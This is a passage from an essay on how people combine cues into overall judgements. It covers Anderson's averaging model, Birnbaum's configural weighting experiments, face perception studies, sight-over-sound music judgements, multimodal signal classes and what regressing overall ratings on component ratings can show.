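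Anderson also used parallelism to argue against Asch. Some participants wrote a paragraph about the person before rating them, which gave the traits ample opportunity to change each other's meaning, and the lines were still parallel. Anderson concluded that each trait had kept a constant value. This goes too far, because traits can change each other's meaning and still leave their average unchanged, as in the example of "calm" and "cruel". Parallel lines rule out only changes in meaning that don't cancel out.

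The constant-weight model also fit the data imperfectly. Anderson himself noted in 1968 that there were "almost always small, significant discrepancies" and that he could not find their source.

### Birnbaum's diverging lines

Michael Birnbaum tried to find the source of these discrepancies. In Experiment I, he described each person with only two adjectives, but drew them from five levels of likeableness, from very dislikeable (such as "mean") to very likeable (such as "trustworthy"). He divided 300 students into three groups of 100, and each group rated its own set of 25 pairs from 1 (dislike very very much) to 9 (like very very much).

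The lines spread apart from left to right rather than running parallel, so improving one trait made more difference when the other trait was good. Between 88% and 89% of the students in each group showed this pattern individually. In Birnbaum's summary, one bad trait produces an unfavourable impression and leaves the other trait with less influence.

The interaction between the two adjectives accounted for 5.0% of the total variance. Birnbaum then transformed the ratings, preserving their order, to make the lines as close to parallel as possible. This reduced the interaction to 0.4%.

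Two explanations remain, and the results of Experiment I fit both equally well. Students might combine the traits non-additively, giving bad traits more weight. Or they might add the traits but use the rating scale unevenly, so that the same improvement in the impression raises the rating more near the top of the scale than near the bottom.

Researchers had already attributed non-additive patterns both to the rating scale and to the judgement itself, sometimes with the same data. In 1962 Anderson found a non-additive pattern in judgements of how severe disturbed behaviours were, and attributed it to the rating scale. Ten years later he reinterpreted these data as evidence that clinical judgement really is non-additive. Krantz, Luce, Suppes and Tversky, who wrote a standard work on measurement, argued in 1971 that if relabelling can remove an interaction, we should attribute the interaction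 to the scale. By that standard, Experiment I would have supported the additive model.

Experiment II varied how students gave their answers. One group rated how much they would dislike each person, which reversed the scale. Another used 20 categories, with a list of awful traits defining the bottom and a list of excellent ones defining the top. A third group marked a point on a line. A fourth searched a list of 22 other adjective pairs for the one closest in likeableness, instead of giving a number or mark. The lines diverged in all four groups. A preference for small numbers, for instance, cannot be the cause, because reversing the scale would then have reversed the pattern. But a defender of the additive model could still argue that all four methods distort impressions in the same direction.

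In Experiment III, 90 students did two tasks with the same adjectives and similar nine-point scales. In the first, they rated people who had both traits, as before. In the second, they imagined two people with one trait each and rated how much more they would like one than the other. If the second task amounts to subtraction, it should produce parallel lines too, and its lines were very nearly parallel. The lines for people with both traits diverged again.

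This counts against the bent-scale explanation. The difference ratings were already parallel, so any relabelling of the scale that made the combined ratings parallel would make the difference ratings non-parallel. To keep the additive model, we would have to assume that students used the scale differently for combinations and differences.

Experiment IV removed the need to assume that the scale was linear in either task. Birnbaum asked 195 students to compare two people who each had two traits. In the crucial comparisons, the two people shared a trait. For example, students said how much more they would like someone loyal and obnoxious than someone malicious and obnoxious. They also compared someone loyal and understanding with someone malicious and understanding. If impressions are additive, the shared trait cancels out of each comparison, so the two differences should be equal.

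These were the mean ratings, where 5 means liking both people equally and 9 means liking the better one very very much more:

| Traits that differ | Shared trait is bad | Shared trait is good |
|---|---|---|
| Phony or sincere | 6.31 (mean) | 7.42 (trustworthy) |
| Deceitful or honest | 6.26 (cruel) | 7.89 (dependable) |
| Malicious or loyal | 6.37 (obnoxious) | 7.58 (understanding) |

The difference was larger in every row when the shared trait was good. No order-preserving change to the rating scale can make 6.37 and 7.58 equal, so a nonlinear response function cannot explain the result. Each student made four such comparisons. Most of the answers went in the predicted direction for 170 students and in the opposite direction for 12, while the other 13 students favoured neither direction. An additive rule would predict an even split between the two directions. Students who ignored the shared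 trait would have given equal ratings in both columns, which would have hidden the effect.

The test still assumes that students give a higher rating to a larger difference between impressions. An additive model could still be correct if students combined traits on one mental scale and used another to compare the people described. Experiment III makes this less plausible, because the values it yielded for single adjectives had a nearly linear relationship with ordinary likeableness ratings.

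Experiment IV also gives some reason to take exact cancellation seriously, contrary to Anderson's view. In Experiment I, the lines for pairs of good adjectives looked parallel. But when Birnbaum worked out the impressions from the order of the difference ratings, the lines for good adjectives seemed to keep diverging in two of the three sets. Students may have run out of room at the top of the scale, which would have made a real interaction look additive.

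### Extra weight for the worst

Birnbaum's explanation for the diverging lines is a rule that he calls the range model. For two components it is:

impression = 0.5(s₁ + s₂) + w|s₁ − s₂|

The first part is the average, and the second adjusts it in proportion to the gap between the two values. If the values are 1 and 5 and w is −0.2, the average is 3, the gap is 4, and the impression is 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.2. We get the same answer by giving the lower value a weight of 0.7 and the higher one 0.3, since 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.2. This is configural weighting, in which a component's weight depends on its rank among the others.

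When w is 0, the model is an ordinary average. When w is −0.5, the impression equals the lower value, and when w is 0.5, it equals the higher one. Something like the last case occurs in taste. Anderson describes work by the psychologist Robert McBride, who found that the judged intensity of a sweet and sour mixture depended only on the stronger taste.

Configural weighting can also reproduce the ratings of the imaginary judge of words and delivery, which were 1, 2, 2 and 5. Suppose poor is worth 1 and good is worth 5. With w at −0.25, the mixed presentations come out at 3 − 1 = 2, and the other two at 1 and 5. The judge's apparent bonus for good words and good delivery together is therefore equivalent to a penalty for the weaker component. We could not work out from any set of four ratings which description is closer to what the judge had in mind.

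The model also shows that a small residual can be weak evidence that a judge combines traits additively. If each adjective has five equally spaced levels, roughly as in Experiment I, and a judge's w is −0.2, the interaction accounts for 4.6% of the variance in that judge's impressions, close to the 5.0% in the students' ratings. An additive model would explain over 95% of the variance, even though the judge gives the worse trait more than twice the weight of the better one.

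In Experiment I, the range model used one extra parameter and accounted for about 80% of what a constant-weight average left unexplained. It had also explained over half of what additive models did not explain in *Morality Judgments* (Birnbaum, 1972), where people rated the morality of pairs of objectionable acts.

Anderson explains diverging lines by differential weighting, in which a component's weight depends on its own value. When Birnbaum fitted this model to the data from Experiment I, the worst adjectives had a value of 1.49 and a weight of 1.92, while the best had a value of 7.83 and a weight of 0.90. The weighted average for a person described by one of each is (1.92 × 1.49 + 0.90 × 7.83)/(1.92 + 0.90) = 3.5, well below the unweighted average of 4.7. Anderson came to see unequal weights as an advantage because they let researchers measure how important a trait is separately from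 how good it is. He says they led to the discovery that people give more importance to negative information.

Both theories therefore give a bad trait extra weight, differential weighting because the trait is bad and configural weighting because it is the worst in the set. "Listless", a mildly bad trait, has the same weight under differential weighting whatever the other traits are, but under configural weighting it counts heavily beside "trustworthy" and lightly beside "mean". The theories also differ when all of a person's traits are good. If three traits are worth 6, 7 and 8, configural weighting still gives the 6 extra weight, while differential weighting need not.

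Birnbaum's data did not settle whether differential or configural weighting is correct. The lines only spread apart, which both theories allow, though differential weighting could also produce lines that spread and then come back together. Configural weighting fitted slightly better and needed fewer parameters, so it is the simpler description of these ratings.

### Why a bad trait might pull harder

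One possible reason is that bad traits are more informative. Birnbaum asked 100 students how widely people with each trait might vary in likeableness. The range tended to be wider for more likeable traits, with a correlation of .91, although neutral and good traits all had similarly wide ranges. For example, nearly all malicious people are dislikeable, but so are some loyal people.

Suppose malicious people range from 1 to 3 in likeableness and loyal people from 2 to 9. The midpoints are 2 and 5.5, which average 3.75. But someone who is both malicious and loyal has to fall within both ranges, between 2 and 3. If the judge takes the middle of this overlap, the impression is 2.5, much closer to "malicious" than to "loyal".

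Mellers, Richardson and Birnbaum (1992) trace this idea to Robert Wyer as well as to Birnbaum. In 1973 Wyer found that people's ratings of adjective pairs correlated highly with the average value in the overlap of the two adjectives' distributions. This explanation partly resembles Asch's, because "loyal" in a malicious person refers to a narrower and less pleasant set of people than "loyal" does alone. Yet anyone who knows the two distributions can calculate the result, though the component ratings alone would not be enough, because a single rating per trait doesn't show how widely people with that trait vary.

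### Later tests

Birnbaum and Jou (1990) tested configural weighting further in *A Theory of Comparative Response Times and “Difference” Judgments*, using a measure of impressions that doesn't depend on ratings. Participants memorised facts such as that Carl was malicious and Bill was loyal, then pressed a key to show which of two people they liked more. People take longer to choose when the two are close in likeableness, so the response times indicate how far apart the impressions are. In the second experiment, where each person had two or four traits, the averaging model that predicts parallel lines did not fit the data. Configural weighting, with more weight on the less favourable traits, fitted both the response times and a separate set of difference ratings. The response times are good support for Experiment IV because a nonlinear rating scale cannot affect how fast someone presses a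 key.

In a more recent test, Birnbaum (2021, *Multiattribute judgment*) asked 104 students how likely they would be to take hypothetical COVID-19 vaccines. The study took place in autumn 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine had US authorisation. The vaccines differed in price, side effects and effectiveness, and some of the 119 descriptions left out one or two of these attributes, which lets researchers distinguish adding from averaging.

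The lines diverged for every pair of attributes, and the estimate of w was −0.21. In descriptions with all three attributes, effectiveness had a weight of 0.59 when it was the vaccine's worst attribute, 0.38 when in the middle and 0.17 when the best. With the estimated values, a constant-weight average puts students' willingness to take a $20 vaccine at about 6 on a scale from 1 to 11 if its worst side effect is a sore arm but half of those exposed to the virus still fall ill. The configural adjustment lowers this to about 4.5.

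The vaccine study is weaker evidence about how people judge in general. Someone who cannot afford a $10,000 vaccine has no reason to care how well it works, so the pattern may reflect sensible thinking about vaccines more than a general habit of giving the worst attribute extra weight. The study also relied on ratings alone. Birnbaum cites the earlier tests based on rank order to argue that a nonlinear rating scale is not responsible for the pattern.

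The extra weight can go to the higher or the lower value, depending on the judge's point of view. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979) found that when people have two estimates of what something is worth, those who identify with the seller give more weight to the higher one, while buyers usually give more weight to the lower one. The same two estimates can produce different overall judgements as a result.

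### Non-additive is not irreducible

These findings count against the view that a weighted sum captures everything reliable in an overall judgement. The interaction was present in most individual students and persisted when the method changed, so it was not due to inconsistent judgements. But the findings give little support to the view that the overall judgement contains something the components lack. Under the range model, two people with the same component values get the same overall rating, and the residual left by a weighted sum comes entirely from the gap between the components. The analyst can calculate that gap from the component values, but the weighted sum leaves it out.

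An analyst who finds a residual in overall ratings should therefore add the gap between the best and worst component ratings to the formula before calling the residual emergent. If most of the residual disappears, the experts were responding to unevenness or to the weakest component. The overall rating would still be emergent in Wimsatt's modest sense, but it could be calculated from the component ratings.

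The range model cannot explain some of Birnbaum's results. Students liked a self-confident, malicious person less than a shy, malicious one, even though "self-confident" made people more likeable than "shy" did in other combinations. In the model, with two traits and w between −0.5 and 0.5, replacing a trait with a more likeable one never lowers the impression. No relabelling of the scale can remove the reversal.

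Birnbaum suspected that "self-confident" was functioning like an adverb, since a self-confident malicious person may be more likely to act on the malice. To test this, he asked 130 more people to rate combinations of good or bad traits with active or passive ones. They liked an aggressive, honest person more than a hesitant, honest one, but liked an aggressive, rude person less than a hesitant, rude one. Good and bad traits generally affected likeableness more when paired with an active trait.

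So a formula can handle these cases too, if it includes how active each trait is. Likeableness ratings alone would not be enough, however they were combined. The same problem could arise with a lecturer's component ratings. For example, a confident voice might make bad content seem more misleading, but a score for how good the voice is may not measure how confident it sounds.

A liking rating also leaves out much of what people learn about a person. Hamilton, Katz and Leirer (1980), in *Cognitive Representation of Personality Impressions*, had people read a series of behaviours, either to form an impression of someone or to memorise the list. Those forming an impression later recalled more of the behaviours. A judge who only kept a running average would not need to remember them, so people seem to organise what they learn about someone as well as evaluate it. Anderson's and Birnbaum's formulas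 may predict the rating correctly without describing how people organise the information.

Anderson's theory also places no limit on how complicated valuation can be. In one study, husbands and wives each judged how badly a child had behaved, received further information separately, discussed the case together, and then judged it again. The lines for intent and damage were parallel both before and after the discussion. Anderson therefore treats the whole conversation as one component with a single measurable value, while describing the conversation as beyond detailed analysis. With a simple integration rule, we can measure how much the conversation changed each spouse's judgement, but we cannot explain why.

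## How cues from face, voice and words combine

Participants in Anderson's and Birnbaum's experiments mostly judged written words. Someone who watches a lecture or interviews a candidate takes in a face, a voice and words at once, and these cues may not combine the way trait words do.

In an early test of how pictures and words combine, Lampel and Anderson (1968) showed women photographs of men, gave two adjectives describing each man's personality, and asked how desirable he would be as a date. The photographs and adjectives varied in a factorial design, as in the parallelism test, but the plotted ratings did not form parallel lines. The adjectives made more difference when the man was attractive. On Anderson's account, an unattractive photograph has more weight in the average, which leaves less weight for the adjectives.

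Birnbaum counted this result among several large departures from constant-weight averaging that uneven use of the rating scale could also explain. Good adjectives raised the ratings of both attractive and unattractive men, but by different amounts, so rescaling the ratings might remove the interaction.

The question raters answer may also matter as much as the photographs and adjectives they see. A man's looks might rule him out as a date, much as an unaffordable price rules out a vaccine, but the same cues might combine differently if raters were deciding whether to hire him.

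### Weighting cues by their reliability

Perception researchers have a model that specifies what the weights should be. Suppose a judge is estimating a lecturer's enthusiasm from 0 to 10. The estimate is 8 from the face alone and 3 from the voice alone. Both are imprecise, because the judge would give slightly different answers on other viewings. Let the variance be 1 for estimates from the face and 4 for estimates from the voice. If the errors are independent, the most precise way to combine the two is to weight each by the inverse of its variance:

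weight of face = (1/1) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8

weight of voice = (1/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.2

combined estimate = 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7

variance of combined estimate = 1 / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8

The judge relies mostly on the face because it is the more reliable cue, and the combined estimate is more precise than either alone. Anderson's averaging formula would also give 7, with weights of 1 and 0.25 and no initial impression. Unlike that formula, the reliability model also gives a reason for the weights and predicts how precise the combined estimate will be.

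Weighting each cue by the inverse of its variance could even explain the result with the photographs. Suppose an unattractive photograph leaves a woman fairly sure of her impression (variance 1), an attractive one leaves her less sure (variance 4), and the adjectives have a variance of 2. The adjectives then get a third of the weight beside the unattractive photograph and two thirds beside the attractive one. Replacing adjectives worth 3 with adjectives worth 6 raises the impression by one point in the first case and two in the second. This explanation works only if unattractive photographs are less ambiguous, as very dislikeable traits were in Birnbaum's data.

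Precision is the inverse of the variance, and in this model precisions add. The face contributes 1 and the voice 0.25, so the judge should have a precision of 1.25 with both. If the judge's precision with the full video were 2, the video would be more informative than the face and voice separately. The judge might, for instance, be using the timing of a smile relative to a word, which neither a silent video nor a sound recording preserves.

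Gold, Mundy and Tjan (2012), in *The Perception of a Face Is No More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, call a result above the prediction superoptimal integration and propose it as a definition of holistic processing. A result below the prediction would mean that the judge lost information in combining the cues. They note that researchers have applied this approach successfully to vision and touch, letters within words, and group decisions.

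### Is a face more than its parts?

Many psychologists believe that people perceive faces as wholes. Behrmann, Richler and colleagues (2015) describe an extreme version of this view, in which the mind does not break a face into parts at all and has trouble accessing them separately. One piece of evidence is that people recognise a nose more easily in its usual face than on its own. Another is that turning a picture upside down makes faces much harder to recognise, but has less effect on recognising most other objects.

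Gold and colleagues tested the idea with the reliability model. They showed people a faint image for half a second, then asked which of six images they had seen. Each image showed a face's left eye, right eye, nose and mouth through small windows, either all together or one at a time. They varied the contrast to find each person's threshold, the level at which that person chose correctly half the time. Sensitivity is 1 divided by this threshold.

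Squared sensitivities add in this task, as precisions did in the example of the lecturer. Gold and colleagues therefore defined an integration index:

index = S²(all four features) / [S²(left eye) + S²(right eye) + S²(nose) + S²(mouth)]

Suppose someone needs 10% contrast to recognise each feature alone. Their sensitivity to each feature is 10, and the squares of the four sensitivities sum to 400. If they combined the separate information from all four features as well as possible, their sensitivity would be 20, their threshold would be 5% contrast, and the index would be 1. If they needed only 4% contrast, their sensitivity would be 25 and the index would be 625/400, or about 1.56, which would mean they recognised the whole face better than the best use of the separate information would allow.

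The average index was 0.82 for the first five people and 0.84 for another five, who saw the features set into an average face so that the images looked less like fragments. The average over all ten people was slightly below 1, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. When ten new people saw everything upside down, the index dropped to 0.51 without the surrounding face and 0.61 with it. Yet people were about as sensitive to single features upside down as upright, so inversion mainly impaired their ability to combine features. The arrangement of a face evidently matters, but in these experiments a familiar arrangement only helped people use what they could already see in each feature. *The perception of a familiar face* (Gold, Barker and colleagues, 2014) extended the finding to faces that people knew well.

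However, the windows were in the same four places on every face, so the spacing of the features could not help anyone tell the faces apart. Shen and Palmeri (2014), in *The perception of a face can be greater than the sum of its parts*, repeated the procedure and obtained a similar index when all the faces had the same configuration, but an index above 1 when configurations varied as they do among real people. The distance between two eyes is not visible in either eye alone, so it is emergent in Wimsatt's modest sense, but researchers could still measure it and add it to the list of components.

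The evidence on emotional expressions is less clear. In one experiment, 16 people judged whether faces were happy or angry while the researchers varied the eyes and the mouth separately. The researchers first measured how well each person could read the eyes alone and the mouth alone, and used the results to equate the two cues. They then combined the cues at different strengths, such as 0.71 of each, 0.87 of one and 0.5 of the other, or 1 of one and 0 of the other. The squares of each pair sum to about 1, so someone who combined the cues optimally would do equally well with every mixture.

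People had trouble recognising happiness from happy eyes above a neutral mouth, and anger from an angry mouth below neutral eyes. A neutral mouth carries no information in this task, so an optimal judge would ignore it. These judges seem to have averaged it in, much as adding a mildly good trait to a description of an excellent person lowers that person's rating. But plain averaging would also have caused trouble with happy mouths below neutral eyes and angry eyes above neutral mouths, and people read those well. People seem to give extra weight to the mouth when judging happiness and to the eyes when judging anger, even when both are equally easy to read alone.

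### Liking and trusting a face

Researchers cannot calculate an integration index for liking a face because, unlike recognising a face or an expression, liking has no correct answer. They have to look for interactions in the ratings instead.

In *Featural processing in face preferences*, Halberstadt, Goldstone and Levine (2003) asked students to rate how much they liked 32 cartoon faces from 1 to 100. The faces were every combination of two versions each of the eyes, eyebrows, mouth, nose and head shape. A second experiment used 27 realistic faces, made by blending the eyes, the mouth and nose, and the hair from three yearbook photographs. Each student rated the whole set six times in the first experiment and eight times in the second, which allowed a separate analysis for each person.

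In both experiments, individual features had larger effects than interactions between pairs of features. As students rated more faces, the feature that mattered most to them came to matter even more, while the interactions stayed about the same. If the same happens to experts who score hundreds of recordings, a weighted sum could reproduce their judgements more easily simply because the task has become routine.

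The researchers analysed only pairs of features, so they could have missed a preference for a particular combination of three or more. They also told students that none of the faces was very attractive, and an interaction might be larger among faces that cover the full range of attractiveness. Birnbaum found a larger interaction between words when the traits included both awful and excellent ones.

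Chen and Chen (2025), in *Is Facial Attractiveness Judgment Holistic?*, took faces that varied widely in attractiveness, split them into upper and lower halves, and recombined the halves. When people rated one half, the other half did not influence their ratings. When they rated the whole face, their ratings reflected separate evaluations of the two halves, which interacted only slightly, and the upper half carried more weight.

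Judgements of trustworthiness seem to work differently. Todorov, Loehr and Oosterhof reported in 2010 that people rated half a face as more trustworthy when it was joined to a trustworthy half than to an untrustworthy one, even though they were told to ignore the other half. The effect shrank when the faces were upside down or the halves were misaligned, a pattern psychologists regard as a standard sign of holistic processing.

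A judge can be unable to ignore part of a face and still combine the parts additively. Suppose a judge tries to rate only the upper half but reports 0.8 × upper + 0.2 × lower. A more trustworthy chin would then raise the rating of the eyes by the same amount whatever the eyes looked like. The judge processes the face holistically in the sense that the lower half always affects the rating, yet the ratings fit an additive model exactly. Evidence against that model would have to show that the chin's effect depends on the eyes.

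The difference matters in practice even if the judge only adds up the cues. An expert who scores a lecturer's eye contact from the full video may unintentionally let the lecturer's voice influence the score. A weighted sum of such scores could still match the overall rating, but the weight on eye contact would no longer measure how much eye contact itself matters.

### Predictions from brief clips

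Defenders of emergence also often cite evidence about how much people can tell from observing someone briefly. *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences* (Ambady and Rosenthal, 1992) combined 38 results from 44 studies in which people judged others from no more than five minutes of behaviour. Researchers then compared these judgements with an outcome, such as whether the person was lying, how supervisors rated a therapist, or how effective a teacher was.

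The average correlation was .39, or about 15% of the variance in the outcomes. Longer clips did not reliably raise the correlation, which was .33 for clips under 30 seconds and .45 for clips of four to five minutes, with no significant trend in between. This looks like evidence of a holistic impression, because if half a minute is enough, judges hardly have time to assess each component and add up the results.

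The speed of these judgements is poor evidence of how judges combine cues, though, because a judge could add up a few obvious cues in seconds and a longer clip might only repeat them. Moreover, judges in the typical study rated separate qualities such as warmth, anxiety and competence rather than giving one overall rating, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the outcome. The meta-analysis is therefore mostly about whether component ratings predict outcomes.

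Across channels, correlations ranged from .26 for judgements from transcripts to .54 for judgements from the face and body together. The correlation was only .28 for judgements from the face, body and speech. Ambady and Rosenthal expected combined channels to do better than single channels, but the differences were not significant.

The figures of .54 without speech and .28 with it come from different studies, not from the same judges rating the same people both ways. The studies differed in whom the judges rated and what they were predicting, and there were so few studies of each combination that chance could easily have produced the fall. The fall is therefore weak evidence that hearing someone makes judges worse at using what they saw.

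An additive model predicts that two informative channels are better than one, so even a clear advantage for full video would not refute it. To test additivity, researchers would need a factorial design, such as one that pairs each of several scripts with both a warm and a cold voice. Ambady and Rosenthal's averages do not include that comparison. Their meta-analysis supports the claim that people pick up useful information quickly, but it gives no evidence on whether the combined effect of the cues exceeds the sum of their separate effects.

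### Judging music with the sound off

An experiment by the psychologist Chia-Jung Tsay (2013) seems to show one modality overriding another. Tsay gave people six-second clips of the three finalists in each of 10 classical music competitions, as sound only, silent video or video with sound, and asked them to pick the winner. According to Live Science, 103 professional musicians and 106 novices took part.

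*The Sight of Music* (2013), a blog post about Tsay's study of musical judgement, reports that 83.3% of people said sound mattered more. Yet those who watched silent video picked the winner 46% to 52% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, while those who heard only the sound did no better than chance. Professionals did no better than novices. Tsay concluded that people depend primarily on visual information when they judge music.

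The third condition makes this conclusion doubtful. People who had both sound and video did about as badly as those who had only sound. If sight had dominated their judgements, they should have done about as well as those who watched silent video. They seem instead to have relied on the sound, as they said they would, and it was misleading or uninformative. Under the reliability model, a useless cue should do no harm because it gets no weight. So the participants combined the cues poorly by giving sound too much weight.

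The experiment suggests that the competition juries' decisions correlated with something visible. Gestures may have swayed the juries, or the better players may also have moved more assuredly. Six seconds of sound may also be too little to distinguish players who are all good enough to reach a final. A critique in The Conversation called Tsay's conclusion "profoundly misleading" on similar grounds. Looks might decide close contests without being the main thing people judge.

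In *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability*, Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) reproduced the advantage of silent video, but concluded from further tests that it holds only under limited conditions. Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023) noted that a reanalysis of those data allows other interpretations. In their own study of competitions in classical piano and the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese folk instrument, they found that the relative influence of sight and sound depended on how the performers compared in quality.

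Experience also affects how people use these cues. In a study of Japanese brass bands described in Neuroscience News' *Judging Music*, musicians who did not play brass relied more on what they saw, brass players judged more accurately by sound, and non-musicians showed no clear preference. The reliability model roughly predicts the brass players' result, since sound is a more reliable cue for someone who knows the instrument.

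*Eye of the Beholder* (Waddell and Williamon, 2017) cites a meta-analysis in which visual information shifted ratings of musical performances by about half a standard deviation. But such an effect could be a fixed contribution from the visual channel.

Waddell and Williamon's own experiment is better suited to finding an interaction. They recorded a pianist playing a three-minute study by Chopin and edited the video into several versions. In one, the pianist lost his place and stopped for several seconds. In another, he made the same error and grimaced with frustration. A third had the grimace without the error, and a fourth had neither. Each of the 105 participants watched one version and moved a slider as they listened to rate the performance.

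The error alone lowered ratings only briefly, and only among musicians. The grimace alone had no effect, but the two together lowered the final rating. Since neither cue had a lasting effect alone, an additive model would predict almost none from the pair, and assigning different numbers to the scale points would not make the results fit. The frustrated expression may have shown viewers how serious the mistake was, or kept it in their memory. The main weakness is the small sample. There were five versions, including one that varied the pianist's entrance, and about 21 people saw each, so the experiment could have missed a small lasting effect of the error or the grimace alone.

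### Redundant, dominant, modulating and emergent signals

Biologists face the same problem when an animal signals with both a call and a display. *Evolution and function of multimodal courtship displays* credits Sarah Partan and Peter Marler with the first classification of such signals. In *Issues in the classification of multimodal communication signals*, Partan and Marler begin with the response to each signal alone. Two signals are redundant if they produce the same response and nonredundant if they produce different ones. The remaining classes depend on what happens when the signals occur together. Hale, Piggott and Swearer (2016), in *Describing and understanding behavioral responses to multiple stressors and multiple stimuli*, give examples:

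| Signals | Class | Response to both together | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Equivalence | The same as to either alone | – |
| Redundant | Enhancement | Stronger than to either alone | Star gobies react more to the sight and chemical traces of a threat than to one of them |
| Nonredundant | Independence | Both separate responses | Wandering spiders respond to scent and vibration in courtship |
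| Nonredundant | Dominance | Only the response to one signal | Mosquitofish follow sight over chemical cues when avoiding predators |
| Nonredundant | Modulation | One signal changes the strength of the response to the other | – |
| Nonredundant | Emergence | A new response | Túngara frogs approach a sound and a sight together that attract them to neither alone |

The rules for combining trait words fit into the classes for redundant signals. *Ten unanswered questions in multimodal communication* (Partan, 2013) divides enhancement into responses that are less than, equal to or greater than the sum of the separate responses. Adding produces the sum. Averaging two equally good traits produces less than the sum if the judge starts from a neutral impression, and the same response as to either trait alone (equivalence) if there is no initial impression. Chen and Chen's attractiveness ratings,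 to which two halves of a face contribute almost independently, also belong among the redundant signals.

In Lampel and Anderson's study, an attractive face in the photograph increased the effect of the adjectives without changing its direction. This is a good example of modulation, provided that the women's use of the rating scale did not create the interaction. The human evidence for dominance is much weaker. Dominance requires people to follow one signal when both are present, but in Tsay's experiment, the obvious candidate, people who had both sound and video did worse than those who had video alone.

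The frustrated pianist is harder to classify. Hale and colleagues propose a statistical rule that an effect is emergent if two signals produce it together but neither does alone, which would make the lasting fall in ratings emergent. Yet a lower rating isn't a new kind of response, and musicians did react to the error for a while without the grimace. Most people would probably say that the expression made the mistake seem worse, which is modulation. If a larger experiment found that the error alone had a small lasting effect, Hale and colleagues' rule would also classify the case as modulation.

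The clearest human candidate for emergence comes from conversation. In *Conversational facial signals combine into compositional meanings that change the interpretation of speaker intentions* (Trujillo and Holler, 2024), people watched an animated figure ask questions aloud while it tilted its head, turned its head, raised its eyebrows, or did two or three of these at once. They then chose among six possible intentions behind each question. When the figure only tilted or only turned its head, they most often thought it wanted information (31% of responses) or clarification (27%). When it did both while saying the same words, their most common answers were scepticism (30%) and disapproval (26%).

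Trujillo and Holler describe this as Gestalt-like, meaning that the whole differs from the sum of its parts. They also found that the parts kept some influence, since interpretations of a combination were closer to those of the signals it contained than to those of signals it lacked. The experiment combined only head and eyebrow movements, so it doesn't show whether a face has a different effect with different words.

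The new answers could also arise if viewers add the evidence from each cue. Suppose a viewer chooses "scepticism" only when the evidence for it exceeds 1, and a tilt and a turn each provide 0.6. Neither movement alone would lead to that answer, but together they provide 1.2, which is enough. A response function that turns impressions into choices among intentions can therefore make an additive impression look emergent if it has sharp steps. The same could be true of the frogs if they approach only when their attraction passes some threshold.

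An overall rating cannot show that a combination of cues produced a new kind of response, because a number can only be higher or lower. If warm words in a flat voice made a lecturer seem sarcastic, a viewer might give the lecture a 2, which would look the same as a 2 for a lecturer who was merely dull.

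## What a regression of overall ratings on component ratings can and cannot show

Anderson and Birnbaum could study how traits combine because they chose which traits appeared together. Researchers who analyse ratings of essays, interviews or lectures usually have only a set of performances, each with an overall rating and several component ratings. Their usual test is to fit the additive model to the overall ratings by regression. If the model fits closely, they tend to conclude that the overall rating contains little beyond the component ratings.

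The method comes from research on expert judgement. *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (Hoffman, 1960) made an early case for describing a clinician by an equation that predicts their judgements. Experts' own accounts were often less helpful. *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (Slovic, 1968) retells a story about a famous radiologist who was asked why a shadow on an X-ray was a tumour and replied, "Because it looks like it!" Other experts list dozens of factors, each with an elaborate rationale, but these may not be the factors they use. An equation at least makes predictions that anyone can check. However, it can match a clinician's judgements without matching how the clinician reaches them, a limit reflected in Hoffman's word "paramorphic".

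Suen and Hung's correlation of .85 between overall and component ratings leaves 28% of the variance unexplained. That variance could be noise, or it could arise because the experts do more than add up the components, or because the list of components is missing something. The 28% could also be too low, if the experts adjusted their component ratings to fit their overall impression.

### Correcting for noise

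Suppose that each rating is the sum of a true score, which is the average that many comparable raters would give, and an error. If the errors in two ratings are unrelated, they make each rating vary more without making the two vary together. The correlation between the ratings is then lower than the correlation between the true scores:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one rating × reliability of the other)

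Dividing the observed correlation by the square root gives an estimate of the true one. Psychologists call this the correction for attenuation. Suen and Hung report reliabilities from .78 to .89 but don't say which scale had which, so the correction has several possible results:

| Reliability of both ratings | Corrected correlation | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| .89 | .85/.89 = .96 | 9% |
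| .85 | .85/.85 = 1.00 | None |
| .78 | .85/.78 = 1.09 | Impossible |

Noise could therefore account for most or all of the 28%. The correlation itself is also uncertain. If it comes from the study's 120 lecturers, sampling error gives it a range of about .79 to .89. With reliabilities of .89, the corrected correlation could then be anywhere from .89 to 1.00, leaving between 0% and 21% of the variance unexplained.

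Suen and Hung also don't say how they combined the six component ratings to get .85. If they averaged them, the average would be more reliable than any single component, because unrelated errors partly cancel out. For example, if each component has a reliability of .85 and correlates .6 with the others, their average has a reliability of .96. If the overall rating has a reliability of .85, the corrected correlation is then .94 instead of 1.00, which leaves 12% of the variance unexplained.

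A corrected correlation above 1 can arise by chance, but it can also mean that the errors are related. In this study they probably are, since the same three experts gave a lecturer both the overall rating and the component ratings. An expert who happens to like a lecturer's manner, or who is in a good mood that day, may raise all seven scores. Comparable raters would not repeat this generosity, so it counts as error, yet it makes the overall and component ratings agree. With reliabilities of .85, the formula becomes:

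observed correlation = .85 × true correlation + .15 × correlation between errors

If the errors correlate at .5, an observed correlation of .85 implies a true correlation of .91, which leaves 17% of the variance unexplained. The standard correction treats the errors as uncorrelated, which gives a true correlation of 1.00. When the same people give both kinds of rating, the correction therefore overstates how much the components explain.

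Noise in the component ratings lowers the fit and can also give weight to a component that has no effect. In a hypothetical case, overall ratings are perfectly reliable and depend only on how clear a lecture truly is. The clarity ratings have a reliability of .7. The voice ratings are perfectly reliable and correlate .6 with true clarity, because clear speakers often have good voices too. A regression on the two components gives voice about a third as much weight as clarity and leaves 26% of the variance unexplained, even though voice has no effect on the overall ratings and no component is missing. Voice gets weight because it helps to make up for the errors in the clarity ratings.

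The error is in the clarity ratings, so a new panel of overall raters would not reveal the mistake. An analyst who reused the clarity ratings would find the same residual and might take its stability as proof that it was real. The analyst needs to collect new component ratings as well.

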